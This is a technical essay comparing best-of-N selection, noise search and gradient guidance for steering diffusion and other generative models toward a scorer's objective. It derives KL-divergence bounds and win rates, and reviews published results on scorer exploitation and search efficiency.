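# Best-of-N Selection, Noise Search and Gradient Guidance as Ways to Impose an Objective on a Generative Model

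## Generators, scorers and the three ways to combine them

A generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of examples, such as images, text, protein structures or movement plans for a robot, to produce new examples of the same kind. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution from which a computer can draw samples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as adjusting the network until its distribution is as close as possible to the unknown distribution the examples came from. This aim does not take into account what a particular user wants. A model trained on bicycle photographs produces typical bicycle photographs, with good and bad ones in roughly the same proportions as in the training set.

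Users mostly want outputs that meet a specific goal, such as a picture that matches their request, a protein that binds to a given target, or a plan that gets a robot to the door. One remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the network further and changes its weights. The methods here leave the weights alone. They add a second program that rates the outputs of the trained generator, called the *base model*, and use the ratings during or after generation. According to *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), these methods often need no training once a rating function exists, and they still work on a model that has already been fine-tuned.

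### From noise to sample

Most research on these methods concerns diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, which dominate the generation of images, audio and video. Both start with Gaussian noise, which for an image is a grid of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The network turns this noise into a picture over many small steps.

Flow models have the simpler arithmetic, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out. Take a real picture x₁ and some noise x₀, and mix them in proportion t:

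x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the picture. (Many papers on diffusion run the clock the other way.) During training the network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the picture, x₁ − x₀. Many different pictures could lie under the same static, so the best available prediction is an average over all of them. To generate, the computer draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction v in K equal steps:

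x(t + 1/K) = x(t) + (1/K) · v(t, x(t))

Each step calls the network once, and compute is usually measured by the number of calls, or function evaluations (NFE). Early diffusion models typically needed 1,000 steps, according to Lai and colleagues. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 30 calls per picture with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev.

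At any time t, one can also jump to the end in a single step along the current direction v, which gives x(t) + (1 − t) · v. This is the *clean estimate*, the model's prediction of the finished sample from a partly denoised one. The prediction is an average, so it is blurry early on. If the noise is compatible with both a blue door and a red one, the estimate shows a purple door. The estimate sharpens as the noise falls, with the layout settling first and the fine detail last. It matters later because it is the only thing resembling a finished picture that exists before sampling ends.

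The update rule above is deterministic. With a deterministic sampler, also called an ODE (ordinary differential equation) sampler, each starting noise fixes one output, so choosing the noise amounts to choosing the picture. A stochastic, or SDE (stochastic differential equation), sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step (*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, 2026), so the same starting noise no longer fixes the result (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). Over many draws, the two kinds of sampler can still produce the same distribution of pictures. With a stochastic sampler, someone searching for good noise can search over the noise added at each step as well as the starting noise.

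Most text generators sample one token at a time and have no Gaussian noise to search. Best-of-N applies to them unchanged, but most work on noise search and gradient guidance deals with diffusion and flow models.

### The scorer and the true objective

A *scorer* is any function that takes a finished sample, usually together with the user's request, and returns one number. It may be an object detector that checks whether a picture contains a bicycle, a physics program that estimates how tightly a protein binds, or a neural network that predicts which of two pictures people would prefer. The *true objective* is what the user wants. For pictures, nobody can write this as a formula, so the scorer stands in for it, and its scores don't always match what the user wants.

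In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site run by their employer where people compare two outputs without knowing which models made them. The scorer gives each picture a number s, and training fits these numbers to the votes under the Bradley–Terry rule, by which picture A beats picture B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)). The votes, and therefore the scores, capture overall appeal well but carry much less information about whether every requested object is in the picture. When Ban and colleagues fine-tuned a strong image model, FLUX.2-dev, to raise this score alone, the score kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. This pattern is called *reward exploitation*, also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation.

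Some scorers miss obvious defects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image was sound and the other had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb or a warped object. HPS, a scorer built from human preference data, rated the sound image higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers they tried, got 133 right. They chose the pairs for this kind of defect, so the figures do not measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, but an optimiser will drift towards such defects if the scorer does not penalise them. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that one scorer gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, so the generator began adding people nobody had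 asked for. It also reports a drift towards anime.

All of these failures appeared in fine-tuning, which can move the network's weights far from their starting values. Choosing among the outputs of an unchanged model may be safer, though how much safer is disputed.

### Distance from the base model

If the scorer is flawed, a high score alone is a poor target. The base model captures much about real pictures that the scorer misses, which is a reason to stay close to it. The standard measure of closeness is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a base model p and a new output distribution q, it is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples x from q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

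Take the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and suppose that the base model gets both colours right in 20% of its pictures. There are then two outcomes, right and wrong. If some method raises the share of right pictures to 50%, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats.

Raising the share to 100% gives a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats, and leaving it at 20% gives zero. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the 50% case gives 0.193 nats. If q puts any weight on something the base model never produces, the divergence is infinite.

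With a score r(x) and a distance in hand, one can state what a well-behaved method should aim at. The *reward-tilted distribution* reweights the base model in proportion to the exponential of the score:

pλ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

λ sets how strongly the score counts, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows the outcome for a few values of λ if the scorer gives a correct picture of a bicycle 1 and an incorrect one 0.

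| λ | Share of right pictures | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1.39 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.45 |

The exponential form has a justification. Writing out the divergence between any distribution q and the tilted one, and rearranging, gives

(average score under q) − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p) = (1/λ) · [ln Z − KL(q ‖ pλ)].

The left side is a method's score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the tilted distribution gives the best possible balance between score and distance, with λ setting their relative weight. It is ideal only relative to the scorer, so if the scorer overrates warped bicycles, the tilted distribution has too many of them.

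Uehara and colleagues treat nearly all the methods for steering an unchanged model as approximations to this target, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also derives both gradient guidance and particle methods from it. Approximation is necessary because computing Z would mean summing over every possible picture, and because the score applies to finished pictures, while sampling has to be steered when the picture is still mostly static. At every step, an exact method would need the average of exp(λ · r) over all the finished pictures the current static could become. The usual shortcut is to score the clean estimate instead. This introduces an error because the score of a muddy purple door is not the average of the scores of a blue door and a red one.

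### One prompt, three methods

*Best-of-N* draws N independent samples from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the bicycle example, generating N = 8 pictures at 30 calls each takes 240 function evaluations. If each picture has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and a scorer that ranks right pictures above wrong ones will select a right one. The shift away from the base model here is almost the same as tilting with λ = 3. In general, a short formula in N limits the size of this shift. The method needs only one score per finished picture.

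*Noise search* uses the scores from one round to choose the candidates for the next. Suppose the first starting noise produces a red bicycle against a green door. The search makes several slightly altered copies of that noise, runs each through a deterministic sampler, scores the pictures, takes the best copy as the new starting point and repeats. Ma and colleagues call this zero-order search. With four copies and six rounds, it generates 24 pictures and uses 720 evaluations. Again, the scorer only has to return a number. Ma and colleagues regard best-of-N as the simplest noise search, since picking among finished samples also picks among their starting noises, but only in the iterative kind do later candidates depend on earlier scores.

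Two other methods are related to these three. *Particle resampling* runs several samples in parallel, scores their estimated clean outputs partway through, then copies the promising samples and drops the rest. *Gradient noise optimisation* improves the starting noise, as noise search does, but by differentiating the score through the whole sampling process, which takes a lot of time and memory.

*Gradient guidance* adjusts a single picture as it forms. At each of the 30 steps, the computer estimates the clean picture, scores that estimate, and calculates the derivative of the score with respect to the partly denoised picture. The derivative shows which small change to each pixel would raise the score fastest, and the computer adds a multiple of it to the ordinary step. In the bicycle picture, the door turns bluer while it is still a smudge, and the remaining steps add detail to a blue door.

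Gradient guidance requires more of the scorer, which must have a derivative and give meaningful ratings to blurry estimates unlike anything it saw in training. Neural networks that rate pictures usually have a derivative, but Uehara and colleagues note that much of the useful feedback in molecular design does not, because it comes from physics simulations or hand-built chemical descriptors. Image scores based on counts have the same problem. Ban and colleagues measure faithfulness to the prompt as the fraction of checklist questions to which a vision-language model answers yes, and this fraction changes in jumps. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem in their own scorer by using the probability that the model assigns to "no", which varies smoothly.

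The methods overlap. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs a group of samples together. At each step, it finds the sample whose clean estimate scores highest and pulls the others towards it, which steers generation without taking a derivative of the score.

### What their advocates disagree about

The most visible dispute is over compute. Best-of-N throws away most of what it generates. Uehara and colleagues consider it highly inefficient when the score is hard to raise, and Kim and colleagues object that the score has no influence until every picture is finished. But the pictures are independent, so eight can be generated on eight chips at once, whereas an iterative search has to wait for each round's scores. Gradient guidance discards nothing, but each step also requires a backward pass, which runs through the scorer and generally the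 generator in reverse to obtain the derivative. The usual count of function evaluations leaves this out, so a method can have a low count and still take a long time to run.

Both gradient guidance and selection have been criticized for exploiting flaws in the scorer. Kim and colleagues, who propose a competing method, describe gradient guidance as prone to reward hacking. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in plain selection, which searches over all possible noise and so quickly converges on whatever the scorer overrates. In their tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the selected images became less varied as the search budget grew. They call this verifier hacking and propose to reduce it partially with searches that stay close to one starting noise.

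A diffusion model trained on recorded robot movements can generate plans, which are sequences of future positions or actions, and a scorer rates each plan by its predicted result. Scoring errors matter more for plans than for pictures because a robot carries the plan out, and a bad plan with a high score can drive its arm into the table. Plans close to the base model resemble movements that really happened, which should help them work on a physical machine, but the best plan for a new task may be one that nobody recorded.

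## The case for drawing many samples and keeping the best

Best-of-N is the simplest way to impose an objective on a trained generator, though critics often complain that it wastes samples. Its main strength is that its output distribution has an exact formula, so we can calculate how far that distribution will be from the base model's for a given N before drawing any samples. The distance is small, and on one common measure of success almost no method could do better without moving further from the base model.

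### The distribution of the winner

For a fixed prompt, assume for now that no two samples get the same score, and let F(s) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores s or less. A sample x with F(r(x)) = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's samples, so F(r(x)) is the sample's percentile, written u from here on.

Before selection, all percentiles are equally common. A tenth of the base model's samples land in its top tenth, whatever the scorer rewards. Now draw N samples independently. The chance that all of them fall below some percentile t is t^N, and this is also the chance that the winner falls below t. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, N · t^(N−1). Selection depends only on the score, so it rescales all outputs at the same percentile by the same factor, and the distribution of the winner is

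q(x) = N · F(r(x))^(N−1) · p(x)

The formula has a factor of N because any of the N draws could be the one that produced x, and a factor of F^(N−1) because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. With N = 16, the best outputs become 16 times as likely as before, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only outputs above the 83rd percentile become more likely.

The KL divergence from the base model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x). From the formula above, that logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) · ln u. Only ln u varies, and integration by parts gives its average:

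∫₀¹ N · u^(N−1) · ln u du = [u^N · ln u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(N−1) du = −1/N

Putting this back in,

KL(q ‖ p) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

When no scores tie, how far best-of-N selection shifts a model's output distribution does not depend on the model or the scorer. For example, best-of-16 shifts an image generator's distribution exactly as far as a robot arm planner's.

The *win rate*, the chance that the best-of-N winner outscores a fresh sample from the base model, is N/(N + 1). If we draw N + 1 samples from the base model, apply best-of-N to N of them and keep the other as the fresh sample, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh sample wins 1 time in N + 1.

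| N | KL divergence from base (nats) | Win rate against one base sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Four samples already give a win rate of 80%. Drawing more can raise it by at most 20 percentage points, while the divergence keeps rising by nearly 1.4 nats each time N quadruples.

### When the formula overstates the distance

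For some years, papers on language models treated ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that in general it is only an upper bound. The formula can overstate the divergence because a language model chooses from a finite list of outputs, some of which may be quite likely. An output with probability 0.3 covers a 30-point range of score percentiles. Its chance of being selected is F^N − G^N, where F is the probability of scoring at most as well as this output and G is the probability of scoring strictly worse. Selection favors higher percentiles, but this preference averages out within the range covered by a single output, which lowers the divergence.

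Their simplest example is a fair coin with heads scoring 1 and tails 0. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N tosses are tails, which has probability 1/2^N. Even for large N, selection can at most return heads every time, which is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats from a fair coin, whereas the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1000. If a tie counts as half a win, a method that always returns heads beats a fresh toss 75% of the time, whereas N/(N + 1) is 99.9% at N = 1000. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound.

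The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no single output has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. For N = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers to open questions normally meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues tried prompts on Gemma 9B, a small language model from Google, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for questions such as what the capital of France is.

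For such cases they propose an estimator that uses one extra number, the probability ε that the base model gives to the winning output:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^N · [ln N + (N − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε)

The first half of the estimator applies the smooth calculation to everything ranked below the winner, and the second half treats the winner as a single slot of width ε at the top of the ranking. For four tosses of the coin, ε is 0.5 and the estimator gives 0.50 nats, compared with a true value of 0.46 and 0.64 from the simple formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimator never exceeds the simple formula. Based on tens of thousands of random trials, they conjecture that on average it never falls below the true divergence, but they have not proved this. A practical limit is that the estimator needs ε, which a language model calculates anyway as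 it writes but an image generator normally does not.

Beirami and colleagues' proof did not cover continuous outputs such as pictures and robot movements. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to them by another route. If a base sample's score is at percentile u, the quantity −ln(1 − u) follows an exponential distribution, whatever the scorer. The best of N samples then corresponds to the largest of N exponential values, and the KL divergence between the distribution of that largest value and the distribution of a single one is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. The same map converts both distributions back to scores and then to outputs. Since applying the same map to two distributions can never increase the divergence between them, the formula is an upper bound for the outputs. Equality holds if the map loses no information,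 as when scores vary continuously and each belongs to one output. If the scorer gives several outputs the same score, the divergence is smaller.

The bicycle scorer from the previous section has only two possible scores, so it lumps outputs together in this way. For best-of-8, the formula gives a distance of 1.20 nats, but the true distance is 0.92 nats.

The correction favours best-of-N. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence, and those who used the simple formula overestimated how far best-of-N moves from the base model.

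### No output becomes more than N times likelier

In the formula for q(x), the factor F^(N−1) is never above 1, so the probability of an output can grow at most N-fold. The same is true of any property an output might have, and the argument doesn't require distinct scores. The winner is one of the N draws, so it can have the property only if at least one of the draws has it. If a base sample has the property with probability a, the chance that at least one of N does is

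1 − (1 − a)^N ≤ N · a

If the base model produces a bicycle with three wheels once in 10,000 pictures, and the scorer wrongly rates three-wheeled bicycles above everything else, best-of-16 will still return one at most 16 times in 10,000. No scorer can push the rate higher, even one designed to do harm. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this ceiling in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* to limit the harm a wrong scorer can do.

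But the ceiling rises with N. At N = 10,000, the same scorer would return a three-wheeled bicycle 63% of the time. The argument also requires the N samples to be independent draws from the base model. It fails for a search that generates new candidates near the previous winner, because those candidates are no longer typical of the base model.

There is no matching floor, so selection can make an output almost arbitrarily rare. With N = 16, the winner scores below the base model's median only once in 65,536 runs on average. The reverse KL divergence, from the base model to the winner's distribution, reflects this loss. Mroueh's bound for it is N − 1 − ln N, which is 12.2 nats at N = 16, against 1.84 in the usual direction. Best-of-N therefore rarely produces outputs that would be unusual for the base model, but it can lose many ordinary outputs that score poorly.

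### A worked example

Suppose the base model draws a single number x from the standard normal distribution, and the score is x itself. Best-of-16 then raises the mean score from 0 to 1.77, and its output distribution has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base model's.

The reward-tilted distribution makes a useful comparison because no other distribution gets a higher average score at the same distance. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(λx) and completing the square gives

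exp(−x²/2) · exp(λx) ∝ exp(−(x − λ)²/2)

The tilted distribution is the same bell curve shifted right by λ, and its divergence from the original is λ²/2. A mean of 1.766 therefore requires λ = 1.766, which gives a divergence of 1.56 nats. Best-of-16 reaches the same mean with a divergence of 1.84 nats, which is 0.28 more. Tilting with a divergence of 1.84 nats would raise the mean to 1.92.

Mroueh shows that this limit is general. If the base model's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² · KL). Here the bound is √(2 · 1.84) = 1.92, the mean of the tilted distribution, and best-of-16 reaches 92% of it. The square root also explains why returns diminish so quickly. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the mean only from 1.77 to 3.24.

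The extra 0.28 nats of KL divergence arise because the winner's distribution is only a little over half as wide as the tilted one. The narrowing doesn't raise the average score, but it does make extreme scores less likely. The base model produces a number above 4 about three times in 100,000. The tilted distribution with the same mean as best-of-16 does so 1.3% of the time, about 400 times as often. Best-of-16 can make any outcome at most 16 times as likely, and it produces a number above 4 about once in 2,000. If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, best-of-16 may be safer despite its larger KL divergence.

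Methods that aim for the tilted distribution also introduce error because they have to approximate it, whereas best-of-N has exactly its stated divergence, or less if there are ties.

### How close to optimal

The comparison above took the scores at face value, but their scale is often arbitrary. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that people's votes between pairs of outputs determine only the order of the outputs. Squaring every positive score would preserve that order, so best-of-N would pick the same winner, but the average score and the tilted distribution would change. They therefore judge methods by win rate, which depends only on the order, and ask which distribution has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence.

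The answer follows from the tilting argument with one substitution. The win rate of a method is the average percentile of its outputs, so the percentile u takes the place of the score, and the optimal distribution is

p(x) · exp(c · u) / Z

where c sets the strength. Best-of-N has a very similar form, since u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) · ln u). It tilts by the logarithm of the percentile where the optimum tilts by the percentile itself. For outputs near the top, where almost all winners are, ln u is nearly u − 1, and the two tilts almost coincide.

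At N = 2, best-of-N has a win rate of 66.7%, and the best possible win rate at the same distance of 0.19 nats is 67.6%. According to Gui and colleagues, the gap is largest at N = 2 and always below one percentage point. By N = 16 it is about a hundredth of a point.

Their proof assumes that scores are continuous and never tie, which is reasonable when there are very many possible outputs and none of them dominates. It also assumes that the score is the true objective, so that the higher-scoring output is also the one the user prefers. It measures unwanted side effects by KL divergence, a choice that Gui and colleagues themselves have doubts about. In their experiments, response length varied a great deal in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

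Those experiments compared best-of-8 with several fine-tuning methods on a public set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Best-of-8 reached a high win rate while barely changing the length of the answers, whereas the fine-tuned models changed much more to reach a similar win rate. Gui and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each method controls its drift from the original model. Fine-tuning optimises against an estimate of the divergence based on a limited number of samples, so it can exploit errors in that estimate. Best-of-N does not need the estimate. They also trained a model to imitate best-of-8, using the best and worst of each group of samples, so that the groups of eight are drawn only for training and not at every use.

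A separate line of results concerns average score. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study a language model that writes m tokens, each drawn independently from the same distribution, with a reward that is the sum of per-token rewards. They set N = exp(m · δ), which limits best-of-N's divergence from the original model to at most δ nats per token. They prove that the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

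The proof has two parts. First, the reward of a long string depends only on how often each token occurs in it, and as m grows, the token frequencies in the winning string settle on those of the tilted distribution, so the average rewards per token become equal. The second part is a lemma that applies to any method. If a method stays within the same KL budget as a tilted distribution of strength λ, and its average score falls short by ε, then its distribution lies within λ · ε nats of the tilted one. In the bell-curve example, at 1.84 nats, best-of-16 falls short of the optimum by 0.15 and λ is 1.92, so the two distributions are 0.29 nats apart.

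The theorem is less useful in practice than it may sound, because real text is not a string of independent tokens and the required N grows exponentially with length. With δ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, N is about 22,000. The theorem also concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence may still grow with length, though more slowly than length does. The finite-size checks are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues found that, for randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the distance was larger but still under 0.5 nats. The scores were random, and a real scorer may behave differently.

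Two years later, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removed the assumption of independent tokens. The same limit holds when each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, as in real language models with a limited context, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring contexts. Because the reward must still be a sum of local terms, the result suits a penalty for repeated words better than a judgement of whether an essay makes sense.

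They also settle when best-of-N and the tilted distribution are exactly equal for a single output with no ties. Setting N · F^(N−1) equal to exp(λ · r)/Z and solving for F gives

F(s) = exp(λ · (s − b)/(N − 1)) for scores s up to a maximum b

The scores must therefore have a ceiling and crowd towards it at an exponential rate. Bell-curve scores have no ceiling, which is why the example above showed a gap. But best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank, so each score can be replaced by the logarithm of its percentile without changing which sample is selected, and these new scores satisfy the condition for every N. In that sense, best-of-N is always exactly optimal for some version of the scorer, though not necessarily the one a user would have written down.

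Exact equality can't hold for a language model because its outputs are discrete, but the discrepancy is tiny. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that it shrinks as 1/d² for d equally likely outputs with logarithmic scores of this kind. With 10 draws and 100 outputs, it is about 0.00002 nats.

All of these results compare best-of-N with an ideal. A more practical alternative is to keep drawing until a sample passes a fixed score and return it, a procedure Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of base samples pass, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as best-of-16, this rule has a win rate of 92.0%, against 94.1% for best-of-16. But it needs fewer draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues judge it the better choice when compute matters more than staying close to the base model. Sriraman and Block find that, among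 all methods that can only draw samples and score them, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on win rate up to a logarithmic factor, even with an imperfect scorer.

### Optimisation power in bits

KL divergence measures how far a whole distribution has moved. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a measure of selection for a single result, based on how hard it would have been to do as well by luck. The method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. If one in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good, the result counts as 10 bits of optimisation.

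With the base model as the measure of what luck would produce, an output at percentile u scores −log₂(1 − u) bits. In nats this is the exponential waiting time from Mroueh's proof, which has an average of 1 for a single random draw. For the winner of N draws the average is easy to find. Picture N light bulbs, each with an average life of one hour and an equal chance of failing at any moment however long it has been on. The first failure comes after 1/N hours on average, the next takes 1/(N − 1) hours more, and so on, until the last bulb alone takes a full hour. The winner is the last bulb, so its average is the harmonic number

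H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

At N = 16 this is 3.38 nats, or 4.9 bits.

| N | Average optimisation power (bits) | Largest gain in log-likelihood, log₂ N (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 1000 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

Much of the difference between the two measures is already present in the N = 1 row. A single random draw involves no selection, so its KL divergence is zero. Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1.4 bits (1 nat) on average, because any outcome is better than some others and a lucky draw may be better than nearly all of them. For the threshold rule, this effect is the whole difference. If the rule accepts the top fraction w, its KL divergence is ln(1/w) nats and its average optimisation power is ln(1/w) + 1 nats.

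For best-of-N the gap between optimisation power and KL divergence is wider, 1.55 nats at N = 16, because the two measures treat the very top of the ranking differently. A winner in the top 1% of base outputs has at least 6.6 bits of optimisation power, and one in the top 0.01% has at least 13.3. But best-of-16 makes an output at the edge of the top 1% 13.8 times as likely as under the base model, and one at the edge of the top 0.01% 16.0 times as likely, so KL divergence treats them almost the same. Whether a run reaches the rarer output is mostly luck, which adds to optimisation power but not to KL divergence, because KL divergence measures only how selection changes the odds.

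After the first few draws, both measures rise by about one bit each time N doubles, so gaining ten more bits requires about a thousand times as many samples.

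## The case for searching over the noise

Best-of-N needs so many samples because it draws each one without using the scores of earlier ones. Noise search uses those scores to choose which noise to try next. If noises similar to a good one also tend to give good pictures, the search can reach scores that independent sampling would almost never produce.

### Two separate choices

A diffusion model can use extra compute to take more denoising steps, but the gains flatten after a few dozen. Ma and colleagues proposed using it to search over starting noises instead, because some give better pictures than others. They treat the scorer and the search algorithm as separate choices, so any scorer can be used with any algorithm.

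The text-to-image experiments used four scorers. The Aesthetic Score Predictor estimates how people would rate a picture's looks and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how closely the picture matches the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human ratings and rankings that covered both looks and prompt match. The fourth scorer, an ensemble, ranks the candidates under each of the other three and averages the ranks, since the raw scores have different scales.

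They compared three algorithms. *Random search* is best-of-N over starting noises, with a deterministic sampler.

In each round, *zero-order search*, the iterative search from the bicycle example, draws N candidates at a fixed distance from its current noise, the pivot, and moves the pivot to the best one. On ImageNet, using more than four candidates per round barely helped, so extra compute goes into more rounds. Small steps slow the search, and large ones reduce variety.

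*Search over paths* works on half-finished pictures:

1. Draw N starting noises and denoise each to a chosen noise level.
2. Make M copies of each partly denoised picture and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise every copy to slightly below the level it had before step 2, score its clean estimate, and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, then keep the best of the N finished pictures.

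In Ma and colleagues' settings, each round raises the noise level by 0.78 and then lowers it by 0.81, so most of the denoising redoes parts of the picture with different noise.

They tested every combination on FLUX.1-dev with DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. The search budget was 2,880 function evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 complete pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, graded the chosen pictures from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and originality. Without search, the average grade was 84.29.

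| Scorer | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Every combination improved on the plain model. Random search, the simplest algorithm, came first in every row. The scorer mattered more than the algorithm. Under random search, changing the scorer moved the grade by up to 2.1 points, while changing the algorithm moved it by at most 1.4.

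The right scorer also depends on the task. T2I-CompBench, another benchmark, checks whether colours, shapes and counts match the prompt. There, random search with ImageReward raised the colour score from 0.77 to 0.83, slightly more than the ensemble did, while searching with the Aesthetic scorer lowered it to 0.76.

The gain on DrawBench came mostly from content. With 64 search iterations, the originality grade rose from 67.6 to 75.4 and the accuracy grade from 89.4 to 93.8, while visual quality rose by only half a point and internal consistency did not change. FLUX already drew clean pictures, and the search found ones that suited the prompt better. The grader is a model, so these figures are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

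Search can also make up for a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ, a text-to-image model that needs much less compute than FLUX, reached a grade of 85.62 with a small search, using about a tenth of the compute FLUX needs for one image. With 2.6 times FLUX's compute, it reached 86.95. PixArt-Σ already scored 84.67 without search, slightly higher than FLUX, so search accounts for only part of its lead. On ImageReward, the small search raised PixArt-Σ from 0.70 to 0.97, level with FLUX, but ImageReward was part of the ensemble used to select the images. On ImageNet, a mid-sized model with search beat a larger one without it when compute was limited, but the smallest model started too far behind to catch up.

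Another advantage of noise search is that it can compare candidates using drafts that take less computation than the final picture. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues spent 50 model evaluations on each candidate and 250 on the final picture, which they made from the winning noise. Spending more than 50 per candidate brought little benefit.

### Where the best-of-N bound stops

Random search over starting noise is the same as best-of-N, so the same bounds hold. With 96 draws, the distribution of the selected noise has a KL divergence of at most ln 96 − 95/96 = 3.57 nats from ordinary Gaussian noise, and the sampler cannot increase this divergence. The search also cannot make any kind of picture more than 96 times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling.

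Both guarantees stop holding once the search draws candidates near an earlier winner, because each round then builds on earlier selection and the effect adds up quickly.

Suppose the score depends on the noise through a single number s, which follows a standard normal distribution for fresh noise. To make a neighbour, mix the old noise with fresh noise:

new noise = 0.9 · old noise + 0.436 · fresh noise

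The second factor is √(1 − 0.9²), which keeps the variance at one. Each round draws four neighbours and moves to the best. The largest of four standard normal numbers averages 1.03, so the average value of s after a round is

0.9 · s + 0.436 · 1.03 = 0.9 · s + 0.449

Starting from zero, this gives an average score of 3.94 after 20 rounds, or 80 scored candidates. Best-of-80 averages only 2.43, and about one fresh noise in 25,000 scores 3.94 or more. By Mroueh's limit on the average score, any distribution with a mean of 3.94 must have a divergence of at least 3.94²/2 = 7.8 nats, whereas the best-of-N formula gives 3.4 nats for 80 samples.

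The local search can therefore go beyond best-of-N's logarithmic limit, but it loses the guarantee for the same reason. Whether this helps depends on the scorer. If high scores are trustworthy, the search can find pictures that best-of-N would need tens of thousands of samples to find. If the highest scores go to warped bicycles, the search can find those too, and their frequency is no longer capped at N times the model's own rate. Ma and colleagues address verifier hacking by keeping each search close to one starting noise, which protects variety across many searches but gives no numerical limit on how far a single search can go.

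The example also overstates the benefit of local search, because its score rises steadily in one direction. In a real model, two similar noises may give quite different pictures. If the noises near a winner score no better than fresh noise, searching there has no advantage.

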